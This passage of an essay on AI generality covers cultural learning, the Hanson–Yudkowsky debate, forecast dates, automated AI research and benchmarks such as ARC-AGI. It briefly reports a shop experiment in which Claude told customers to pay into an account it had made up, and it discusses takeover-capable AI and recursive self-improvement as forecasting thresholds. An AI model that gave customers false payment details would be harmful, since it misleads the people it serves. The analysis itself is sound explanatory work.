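- If it passes on 50%, it will end up with 4 techniques.
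- If it passes on 90%, it will end up with 20.
- If it passes on 99%, it will end up with 200.

The groups are equally inventive, and the last has fifty times as many techniques as the first. But starting from none, it takes about 70 generations, or some 1,700 years, to get even halfway to 200. Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland reached a similar conclusion in 2012 with much more detailed simulations, in which how accurately individuals copied each other mattered more than how often they invented things.

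Real groups also lose knowledge when copying fails. Henrich describes the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, who lost many of their older members to an epidemic in the 1820s. The survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows until visitors from Baffin Island taught them how about forty years later.

So a small change in the brain could have produced a vast gap, as Yudkowsky argues, even if the gap consists of accumulated knowledge and took a long time to open, as Hanson argues. The archaeological record fits both claims. In a 2024 study, Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault examined stone tools spanning 3.3 million years and found that toolmaking methods did not become too complex to explain without accumulated culture until about 600,000 years ago, long after brains had begun to grow.

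It remains unclear what the small change was. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* warns against inferring it from modern humans, because our ancestors had some culture for about ten thousand generations, and during that time it shaped which genes were useful. Children's talent for copying might have started the process, or it might have evolved later because there was so much worth copying. Stout and Hecht (2017) find it puzzling that more species have not evolved cumulative culture, given its obvious benefits. They trace the human version to skills that other primates share, such as handling objects and coordinating hand and eye, which fits a gradual beginning better than a single new mental faculty.

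### Which part is general?

We can read this history in two ways. People may have a general learning algorithm that would do well with almost any data. Or their algorithm may be less remarkable and their data unusually general, because culture gives every child thousands of solutions that earlier people found. The moon landing fits both readings. People whose brains evolved in Africa designed a rocket that worked in the vacuum of space, which suggests a very general algorithm. But the man NASA put in charge of that rocket, Wernher von Braun, had spent years building missiles for Nazi Germany, which suggests that experience with rockets mattered more.

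Pure trial and error can't explain human inventions. Suppose a recipe for making a plant safe to eat has ten steps, with ten options for each. There are ten billion possible recipes, and 500 people each trying a new one every day would need about 55,000 years to test them all. But if each correct step helps a little by itself, people can find the steps one at a time in at most 100 trials. The amount of intelligence culture needs therefore depends on whether partial solutions are useful, which they often are for food but much less so for moon rockets.

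*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* draws the usual conclusion that AI progress could be very fast if one algorithm drives performance everywhere, as in Epoch AI's deep world. If general intelligence is a collection of narrow abilities, the paper says progress will be slow, perhaps so slow that companies won't pay for it. That last claim now looks doubtful, since companies have paid for improvement in one field after another.

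The cultural reading can favour *faster* progress in AI, because a language model can take in culture much faster than a child. Someone who read for eight hours every day for 60 years, at 250 words a minute, would read about 2.6 billion words. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 4,000 times as much. A language model could also tell Burke and Wills how to prepare nardoo. Once a model has learned a skill, its developer can copy it perfectly, whereas a surgeon can pass on her skill only by spending years training someone else. In the calculation above, perfect copying means the stock of techniques never stops growing.

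Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that the ability to pass on learning won't give AI a leap like the human one. For most of our evolutionary history, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Progress sped up once human ancestors could pass on what they had learned. AI training has no similar loss to fix, because developers keep what a model learns and start from a culture that is already written down.

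That is a good objection to assuming AI will follow the human timeline, but AI might still leap ahead in two ways. Much of human skill, such as how to weld a joint or calm a baby, was never written down, and models might suddenly improve when they get that kind of experience. AI systems might also start to build a culture of their own. Written human knowledge grows slowly, at the rate people add to it, but the supply of knowledge could grow much faster if thousands of AI copies make discoveries and the next model learns all of them.

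### The debate in late 2026

Some of what Hanson and Yudkowsky expected has since become testable.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Language models learned from text without it |
| Which will come first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | AI is far ahead |
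| Will AI projects be able to share their improvements? | Hardly | Yes, as designs become more alike | Most leading models use versions of one design, the transformer |
| How much computing power will human-level AI need? | A 2008 desktop computer, or less | A great deal | Leading models need data centres |
| Will AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Much less than Hanson thinks | Yes | Language models do, but some game-playing programs don't |

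Hanson's predictions were more accurate on sharing and computing power, which matter most for whether one small team could overtake everyone else. Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc. He might also be right that a human-level mind could run on an old desktop, since nobody has shown that it can't. But anyone who planned around that estimate would have been badly surprised.

The evidence on accumulated knowledge is mixed. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without seeing any human games, and within three days it was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence against Hanson's view, because centuries of human Go theory had turned out to be unnecessary. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to work without such knowledge. Language models, which are much broader, depend on human writing. They have now used it to prove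 things no human had proved, so a system that needs human knowledge to start with can still go beyond it.

Yudkowsky has also claimed that models like GPT-3 refute Hanson, who, according to Yudkowsky, expected AI to need separate training for each field. One fairly simple design does now cover a very wide range of tasks, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of the mind, but neither man clearly predicted this at the time. Yudkowsky also guessed that about ten big insights were missing, while Hanson expected a great many small ones. These estimates are just as hard to judge, because the transformer was a big insight and engineers have added a great many small ones since.

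Nobody has yet seen AI leap ahead suddenly, or "foom", but mathematics gives some idea of how quickly it can cross the human range. AI went from olympiad gold medals in July 2025 to proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. Those sixteen months are far longer than the weeks or hours imagined for a foom, though far shorter than the thirty years chess took. Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that November, so the very rapid advance did not leave either company alone in front.

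## How do assumptions about generality change the forecast dates?

AI may take much longer to match people at running a hospital or repairing a roof than at mathematics. When AI becomes dangerous therefore depends on which abilities the danger requires and whether AI gains them at the same time.

Here is an invented example. Suppose AI reaches the level of a good human professional at five kinds of work in these years:

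| Ability | Year (invented) |
|---|---|
| Writing software | 2026 |
| Designing and running computer experiments | 2027 |
| Persuading people | 2028 |
| Managing an organisation | 2031 |
| Skilled manual work | 2036 |

If AI is dangerous only when it has all five abilities, the forecast date is 2036. If the first three are enough, it is 2028, and if any one is enough, it is 2026. Two forecasters who agree on every row could therefore disagree by ten years about when AI becomes dangerous.

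In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in April 2025, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expected AI to transform the economy gradually, over decades. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied that they were asking about different quantifiers ("every" and "some"). AI will take a long time to replace every job, because the most cautious hospitals and law firms will hold out. But Cotra was asking where the first explosive consequences would appear, and people who use AI to do harm don't wait for a regulator's approval.

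If all five kinds of work depend on one general ability, faster progress brings their dates closer together. Suppose this ability starts at 0 points in 2026 and rises by one point a year, and the five kinds of work need 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 points. This gives the same dates as before. If a better training method raises the pace to five points a year at the start of 2027, AI becomes able to do persuasion and management during 2027, and manual work in late 2028 instead of 2036. If the abilities were separate and the new method helped only with persuasion, the date for manual work would still be 2036.

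A single factor also changes the odds when nobody knows the dates. Suppose each ability, taken alone, has a 50% chance of arriving by 2032.

| How the five dates are related | Chance that all five arrive by 2032 | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 3% | 97% |
| Correlated at 0.5 | 17% | 83% |
| Always arrive together | 50% | 50% |

Someone who thinks AI abilities develop together should worry more about dangers that need many abilities and less about dangers that need only one. Even in Epoch AI's contingent world, where the abilities are separate, their arrival dates would be somewhat correlated because the same companies fund them all.

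### Every task or every occupation?

In its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, AI Impacts asked about full automation in two ways. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. AI Impacts asked both groups to consider only feasibility, not adoption.

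| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks, but it is 69 years later.

The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered several specific jobs, including surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last automated. That would have drawn their attention to the jobs that take longest to automate. People who think about "every task" in the abstract may picture a typical task instead. If so, neither median is a reliable guide to when AI will acquire the ability that takes it longest. The medians also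 changed by 13 and 48 years between two surveys only a year apart.

More recent forecasts give much earlier dates, but for a variety of events:

| Forecaster | Event | Central estimate | Year of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything | 2026–27 | 2025 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027* | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 2026 |
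| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | 2032 | 2025 |
| Toby Ord, Oxford philosopher | AI that could take over the world if it wanted to, and that doubles the pace of science | 2038 | 2026 |
| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | AI that can do all remote work | 2045 | 2025 |

Kokotajlo and Erdil forecast breadth, Patel forecasts adaptability, and Ord defines his event by its consequences. Kokotajlo, Patel and Erdil leave out manual work. Doing the same in the invented example removes its last row and would move its "all" date from 2036 to 2031.

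Different definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil forecast the same event, AI that could replace 99% of the jobs people were then doing entirely remotely. Their median forecasts were 4, 13 and 40 years away. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later and Erdil has moved his earlier, but they remain far apart.

Each forecaster is also very uncertain. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that the event he is forecasting will have happened by then, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. A politician who hears "2030" or "2038" will probably imagine a much narrower range.

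### Is "human-level" the wrong threshold?

Some critics of "human-level" as a threshold would instead ask separately when AI will be able to do each thing people worry about, such as speeding up AI research, resisting human control, or putting large numbers of people out of work. An AI's weakness is reassuring only if it would prevent the particular harm. For example, an AI that can't tell a good joke could still automate accountancy.

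Games show that a machine can beat people without having every skill that people use to win. Early champion chess programs were probably worse at judging positions than the grandmasters they beat, but they made up for it by searching far more moves. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones, a threat the program failed to detect. A list of the skills needed for superhuman Go would surely have included detecting this threat, yet the program was stronger than any professional in ordinary play. However, once Pelrine knew about the weakness, he could exploit it repeatedly.

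Human level can also be too low a threshold. An AI exactly as good as one researcher, at the same speed and cost, would speed up research no more than hiring one more person. If human-level AI transforms research, it will be because developers can run thousands of copies, or because the AI works faster or costs less than people.

Ord defends the concept of AGI by comparing it to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can usefully plan to climb through the cloud, even though they won't be able to say exactly when they have entered it. The concept becomes less useful as AI gets close to it, and Ord thinks AI is already in the mist. This seems a fair compromise, because "human-level" was a good enough label when such systems were decades away, but a government in 2026 can't use it to decide which model to worry about.

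A drawback of thresholds based on consequences is that they depend on the rest of the world as well as the AI. An AI that could take over a poorly defended world might fail in a better defended one. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, which asked about deaths and damage, therefore combined predictions about AI with predictions about how well people would respond.

### Ord's fourteen mistakes

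In July 2026 Ord listed fourteen mistakes that he often sees in AI forecasting. Six of them bear directly on generality:

- assuming that abilities arrive together
- using the same words for very different events
- confusing intelligence with capability
- believing that the current benchmark is the last one AI has to pass
- imagining that AI research is just programming
- assuming that AI research is just hill-climbing, meaning that researchers make small changes and keep whatever helps.

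Six more mistakes concern evidence. Forecasters extend a trend without knowing what level it has to reach, assume that money and computing power will keep growing at the same rate, report what could happen as what will happen, leave out the error bars, dismiss experts who disagree, and trust their first impression of a model. The other two mistakes concern planning. People treat uncertainty as a reason to carry on as usual, or choose the plan they would regret least over the one that would do the most good.

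Ord uses the list mainly to argue for wide uncertainty, with a good chance that AGI is more than a decade away. But assuming that abilities arrive together can make a forecast too late as well as too early. Someone who waits for all of them to arrive may miss a danger that requires only some of them.

Ord explains the difference between intelligence and capability by imagining a superintelligent AI that has just finished training in a data centre. He compares it to an exceptionally bright graduate, who could go into any profession but would start at the bottom. Running Apple takes knowledge of its culture, the trust of colleagues, and experience of crises that may come once a decade. He thinks the AI might need between six months and 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the job. Thousands of copies could pool their experience, but they would still have to wait for a recession to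 gain experience of one.

This hypothetical AI is very adaptable but much less broad. Whether the delay makes anyone safer depends on the danger, because an AI would need the board's trust to run Apple but wouldn't need anyone's trust to start hacking.

### Why the gaps may last

Many forecasters accept that AI is uneven now but expect the gaps to close. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner gives four reasons why the gaps may not close soon.

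The first is verification. Developers can train AI intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answers, but nobody can quickly check a business strategy, which may take years to succeed or fail. Toner's more everyday example is planning the summer for several children, with camps that differ in length, reviews and which friends are going. This isn't intellectually demanding, but the result is hard to score.

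Jobs also differ in how easily an AI can be given the context it needs. A programmer can paste the relevant code into a model. A colleague of Toner's who manages research grants at Georgetown University works with several awkward websites, partly outdated guidance, and people whose help she has to ask for in the right way. Much of what she knows isn't written down, and an AI that mastered Georgetown's system might have to start again at another university.

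Some settings also have adversaries. A scientist using AI in her own lab wants it to succeed, but an AI that deals with the public or an enemy army will meet people trying to trick it. Finally, much work is physical, and the line between physical and mental work is blurry. Toner's husband is a chemist whose research involves building parts that don't quite fit and working out why. An adviser could help him over a video call, but only by drawing on decades of tinkering.

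A 2025 experiment at Anthropic, in which its model Claude ran a small shop for employees, shows what such gaps can look like in practice. Claude managed to choose products and set prices. But it also passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes at a loss, and sometimes told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

The mathematical results of late 2026 fit Toner's point about verification well. Context looks less likely to last as a barrier, because AI that could learn on the job would pick up much of Georgetown's unwritten knowledge. Adversaries are a much bigger problem for a company that has to defend an AI every day than for a criminal who can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

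Toner doesn't deny that AI could eventually surpass people at everything, or that it could be very disruptive soon. She compares the transition to mixing hot and cold fluids, which predictably end up lukewarm but form violent swirls of hot and cold first. In the invented example, two people who agree about 2036 should still care a great deal about what happens in 2028.

### Could automated AI research fill the gaps?

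The main reply to Toner is that AI needs only the ability to do AI research, because it can then work out how to fix its other weaknesses. If that is right, the most important date is when AI masters this one narrow field, and the other dates will follow soon after. AI research also suits AI well, since much of it is programming, the experiments run on computers, and it needs no manual labor. The argument requires only that research be fast enough to bring the later dates forward, not that progress come in a sudden leap.

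Toner's clearest example of this outlook is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 a primary-school pupil and GPT-4 a bright teenager, then continues in a straight line to an automated AI researcher. This places AI on a single human scale, where each level includes all the abilities of the levels below it.

The evidence from OpenAI shows a less even climb. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer, finished research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates:

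| Research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rate doubled on the shorter tasks in seven months and rose even faster on the longer ones. But it varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both are part of building AI, so AI research itself requires several abilities that AI gains at different times.

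The slowest parts of a project limit how much AI can speed up the whole. Suppose AI did 46% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed. The project would finish 1.85 times as fast (1 / 0.54). To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90% of the work. The real effect of OpenAI's agents could be larger or smaller than this, because the 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to give them, and someone has to find and repair the failures. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed a person to step in. OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development", according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

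Google DeepMind was more cautious about its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, although AI had automated parts of it. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). That figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because a brief instruction from an engineer may count as steering, and a code change is not a research task.

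Within weeks, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called self-improvement a major factor in the quality and rapid release of the Gemini 4 models, with four versions between 13 October and 18 November. He may have been describing progress made after the October report, or using a looser standard. He also said that people would keep overseeing the process.

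The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic, where METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to confidential information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the conclusions. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.) According to this summary, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. But outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

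We can apply those figures to the invented example with a single general ability. If progress doubled at the start of 2027, manual work would arrive in mid-2031 instead of 2036. It would arrive in late 2033 at 1.3 times the old pace, and in 2030 at three times the old pace. Any further acceleration would make these dates earlier.

However, that calculation assumes faster progress in every kind of work. Mowshowitz states the doubling in terms of an index that Epoch AI builds from benchmark scores, and benchmarks mostly cover work that is easy to check. Twice as much progress on benchmarks needn't mean twice as much at managing people or fitting pipes.

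AI also seems weaker at having new ideas than at carrying out experiments. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether leading models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time. This supports Ord's point that AI research is more than programming. But the test covered only one technique, and a published success is a high standard that most human researchers would probably fail to match too.

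If AI automates the whole research process, it will probably close some gaps much sooner than others. Better training methods might let models learn from fewer examples or remember what they learn on the job, which would help with context and with tasks that are hard to check. Building robots would still require factories, and some lessons about running a company would still take years to learn. So automated research could bring forward most of the dates in the example without making them all the same.

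### Can AI learn costly work from cheap practice?

How far the forecast dates converge depends partly on transfer, meaning how well an AI can apply what it learns from one task to another. Narayanan argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can advance. To learn to book travel or advise clients, an AI has to practise inside real organisations, where data accumulate slowly and mistakes are expensive. He treats slow data and expensive mistakes as separate obstacles. A flawed research report wastes some of the reader's time, but buying the wrong flight wastes money, so companies are slower to let an AI practise booking travel.

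Cotra thinks AI might avoid most of this by practising on games, code and simulations. She suggests that ten million rounds of various video games might reduce the number of real examples an AI needs to become a lawyer from ten million to ten thousand. Suppose a hundred law firms each supply a thousand cases a year. They would take a century to supply ten million cases, but only about five weeks to supply ten thousand.

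They also disagree about why AI agents are unreliable. Narayanan had seen no sign in 2025 that more computing power alone would solve the problem. Cotra suspected that agents lacked one or two abilities that every task needs, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from a few examples. If she is right, those abilities act like the single factor in the invented example, and agents could become capable of many kinds of work at about the same time. She also suggested that the unevenness might disappear all at once rather than gradually, partly because companies see a fully general system as their main goal and put only as much effort into products as they must.

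Later evidence is mixed. When Cheng and colleagues trained models on one field at a time, skills such as reading tables improved substantially only when the models practised on the same kind of problem. This is evidence against easy transfer, although the training was far less varied than what Cotra describes. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is evidence of rapid learning, but only in a setting where mistakes do no harm.

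Narayanan said he would change his mind if developers taught an AI a real-world skill almost entirely in the lab. His examples were driving, planning a wedding, and interviewing a client and drafting an effective legal complaint. Cotra wanted to test how quickly models learn something new, but she hadn't found a good test because outsiders rarely know what a model has already seen in training. In one attempt, researchers gave a model a phrasebook for a language missing from its training data. The model learned some of the language, but Cotra and Narayanan agreed that fluency would be the convincing result.

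## What should AI benchmarks measure?

Few AI benchmarks measure learning as directly as the phrasebook test Cotra and Narayanan had in mind. Most are lists of questions, scored by the share a model gets right. Whether that is good enough depends on what makes human intelligence general. If it is a full set of mental abilities, a benchmark should test each one. If it is efficient learning, a benchmark should measure that instead, and a count of right answers could be very misleading.

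The table shows four designs and the assumption about people behind each.

| Design | What it measures | Assumption about people |
|---|---|---|
| Ability profile | Ten mental abilities | They are general because they have all ten |
| Learning efficiency | Skill gained from a few examples | They are fairly general because they learn a lot from a little |
| Breadth and level | Performance on a wide range of tasks | They are general because they can do many kinds of work |
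| Adaptation speed | Time taken to learn useful tasks | They are specialised, so they make a poor standard |

### Ten abilities, ten points each

The AGI score that Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025 takes its list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which combines Carroll's three layers with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. Each of ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 counts as an AGI. Many of the tasks are easy for people. For example, a model has to predict what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete. In another task, a shopper picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy crisps inside, and the model has to judge whether she is likely to know about the mould.

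| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Both models are now well behind the leaders, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. At the time, Hendrycks and colleagues thought AI was unlikely to reach 100 within a year.

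"A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that other weights would be reasonable. Three of its ten abilities concern memory, which was GPT-5's weakest area. Counting those three as one ability and weighting the resulting eight equally raises GPT-5's total from 57 to 65.

Adding up the points also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power, and warn that an AI with 90 points but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. The comparison isn't exact, because a total limited by the weakest score would put GPT-5 close to zero, even though hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT in 2025. Still, a missing ability can rule out particular jobs without making a system useless, which is a good reason to follow the paper's advice and report all ten scores as well as the total.

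The score mostly measures breadth. Only one point depends on what the paper calls adaptation, and GPT-5 didn't earn it. The paper's example is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person has to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number from the examiner's "right" or "wrong". Four more points depend on finding rules in examples and ten on storing new memories, so learning accounts for about 15 points in all. Aguilera Briones sees a similar gap. Because psychologists settled the list of abilities in advance, a developer can't pick the tests its model is good at, but the model could still pass without showing that it can cope with unfamiliar conditions.

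Developers can also use a model's strong abilities to hide its weak ones, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". For example, a model with no long-term memory can reread a long record of past work each time, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. People use diaries and search engines too, so needing such workarounds doesn't prove that a mind isn't general. The workarounds become a problem when they stop working, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect rereading to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

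### How much skill from how little experience?

Chollet shows why skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence by describing a simple program that stores situations from a video game, along with a good response to each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its response. With unlimited practice data, it could master any video game, but it would have no useful response to a situation unlike those it had stored.

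He says we can measure efficiency in acquiring skills, which is what he means by intelligence, only in relation to four things:

- **Scope** is the range of tasks we are interested in.
- **Priors** are what the system knows before it starts.
- **Experience** is the information about the task that it gets while learning.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far the test situations go beyond that experience.

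If we leave out some averages and weights, his formula for one task is:

intelligence = skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task. Both start with priors of 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.2 and the other needs 0.5. The measure divides by the sum of priors and experience, which is 0.3 for the first system and 0.6 for the second, so the first is twice as intelligent on this task. If the test only repeats situations from training, generalisation difficulty is zero, so the measured intelligence is also zero, however good the score.

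Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system because, like Legg and Hutter's measure, they depend on the lengths of shortest programs. Chollet's practical substitute was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles published in 2019. Every test-taker gets the same few examples, which limits experience. To make the priors similar, the puzzles leave out words, arrows and pictures of things such as cats, and require only something close to the core knowledge that Spelke and others attribute to infants, which covers objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

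### An ARC puzzle step by step

Each puzzle has about three demonstrations, each showing a grid of coloured squares before and after some change. The test-taker then sees a new "before" grid and has to draw the "after" grid, with the right size and every square correct. Chollet allowed three attempts.

Here is a small invented puzzle based on a rule from his paper. R is red, B is blue and a dot is an empty square.

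```
Demonstration 1         Demonstration 2         Test

R . . . B   . . . R B   . . . . .   . . . . .   . R .
R . . . B   . . . R B   B . . R R   B R R . .   . . .
. . . . .   . . . . .   . . . . .   . . . . .   . . .

. B .
```

1. In the first demonstration, the two red squares touch and move together, so we treat them as one object. It moves three squares to the right.
2. "Move red three squares to the right" fits that demonstration but not the second, where red moves two squares to the left.
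3. In both cases red stops when it touches blue. "Move red sideways until it touches blue" fits both demonstrations.
4. In the test, blue is below red, so moving sideways would never bring them together. The simplest rule that still works is "move red towards blue until they touch".
5. Red therefore moves down two squares and stops just above blue.

This is much like the forager's problem with the eighth mushroom. The demonstrations don't logically rule out other answers, so a solver needs the right expectations to choose the intended one. People find the puzzle easy because they expect objects to hold together and to stop when they hit something. A mind without those expectations might do badly on ARC and still learn other things well, so the test measures a specifically human kind of adaptability, as Chollet intended.

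### Three versions in seven years

ARC lasted longer than most AI benchmarks, but its newer versions have fallen quickly.

- **ARC-AGI-1** is the original. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, and by 2026 the best models were close to full marks, according to *PotARCin* (2026).
- **ARC-AGI-2** came out in 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format. The winning contest score rose from 24% to 91.25% in a year.
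- **ARC-AGI-3** replaced the puzzles with unfamiliar games in March 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1%, as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports. By September the best score was 99.9%.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on what a model can retain between moves. In the standard set-up, it can carry forward only the notes it writes. With a "provider adapter", its hidden reasoning also carries over, and software condenses long conversations. The table combines results from Faisal and from ARC Prize, which runs the tests.

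| Model | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard set-up, which also gives a fair comparison between companies. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The adapter is also the better guide for forecasting what AI can do, since developers will give their models whatever memory helps.

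### Did GPT-6 Astra learn faster than people?

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on ARC-AGI-3 and counted the actions they took on each level. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could finish the games. The baseline is the median for people who completed the level, and leaving out everyone who gave up makes it harder to beat.

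This is strong evidence of adaptability, but the number of actions measures only experience within the game. Chollet's formula also counts what the player knew beforehand. People start the test with decades of experience, and Astra starts it after training on an enormous amount of text and an unknown amount of practice on similar games. We can't tell from the action count how much of its success came from learning during the game.

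Efficiency also depends on which resource we count. Chollet mentions computing power, time, energy and risk as alternatives to experience. Astra's run cost about $17,000. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted plus $5 per game completed, so $17,000 would have paid for more than 900 completed games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* therefore plots scores against cost.

### How much of the score belongs to the engineers?

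Chollet says that when an engineer studies a test and writes a program to solve it, the only intelligence at work is the engineer's. The contest systems fall somewhere between such a program and a system that works everything out for itself. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, it tries a few moves, forms a theory about the rules, and records what it has confirmed or ruled out in files it can consult later. It does no training on the test games, so it learns their rules as it plays. But Frieder credits the result to many separate design and training choices, all made for this contest.

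More surprisingly, Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, higher than any contest winner in 2025. The language model that Frieder started from has 176 billion parameters, over 2,000 times as many. So a moderately good score doesn't require anything like broad intelligence.

*PotARCin* proposes a stricter standard, under which a model that has worked out a puzzle's rule should also be able to use it in closely related tasks. This seems sensible, because someone who understands a rule such as "red moves towards blue" can also spot a mistake in another person's answer or invent a new example. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the ARC result impressive but says nobody knows how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the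 real world. ARC Prize itself says that a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### Levels of AGI and tests of paid work

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, a grid that classifies AI systems by performance, from "emerging" to "superhuman", and by whether they are narrow or general. They classed ChatGPT, for example, as general but only emerging. To count as general at a given level, a system has to reach that level on most of a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. The grid's main advantage over a single score is that it separates breadth from skill.

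Goldfeder and colleagues call this kind of AGI infeasible because no system with finite resources could perform well at everything. The definition requires only most tasks, though, which weakens their objection. Choosing the tasks is a bigger difficulty. Suppose a model ranks as follows among skilled adults on five tasks, and "most" means at least three.

| Task (invented) | Percentile |
|---|---|
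| Programming | 99th |
| Proving theorems | 97th |
| Translating contracts | 92nd |
| Planning a family's summer | 40th |
| Calming a frightened patient | 20th |

Three of the model's results are above the 90th percentile, so it counts as an "expert" AGI. If we replace the contracts task with running a shop, and the model ranks at the 35th percentile there, only two results reach the 50th. The same model then drops from "expert" past "competent" to "emerging".

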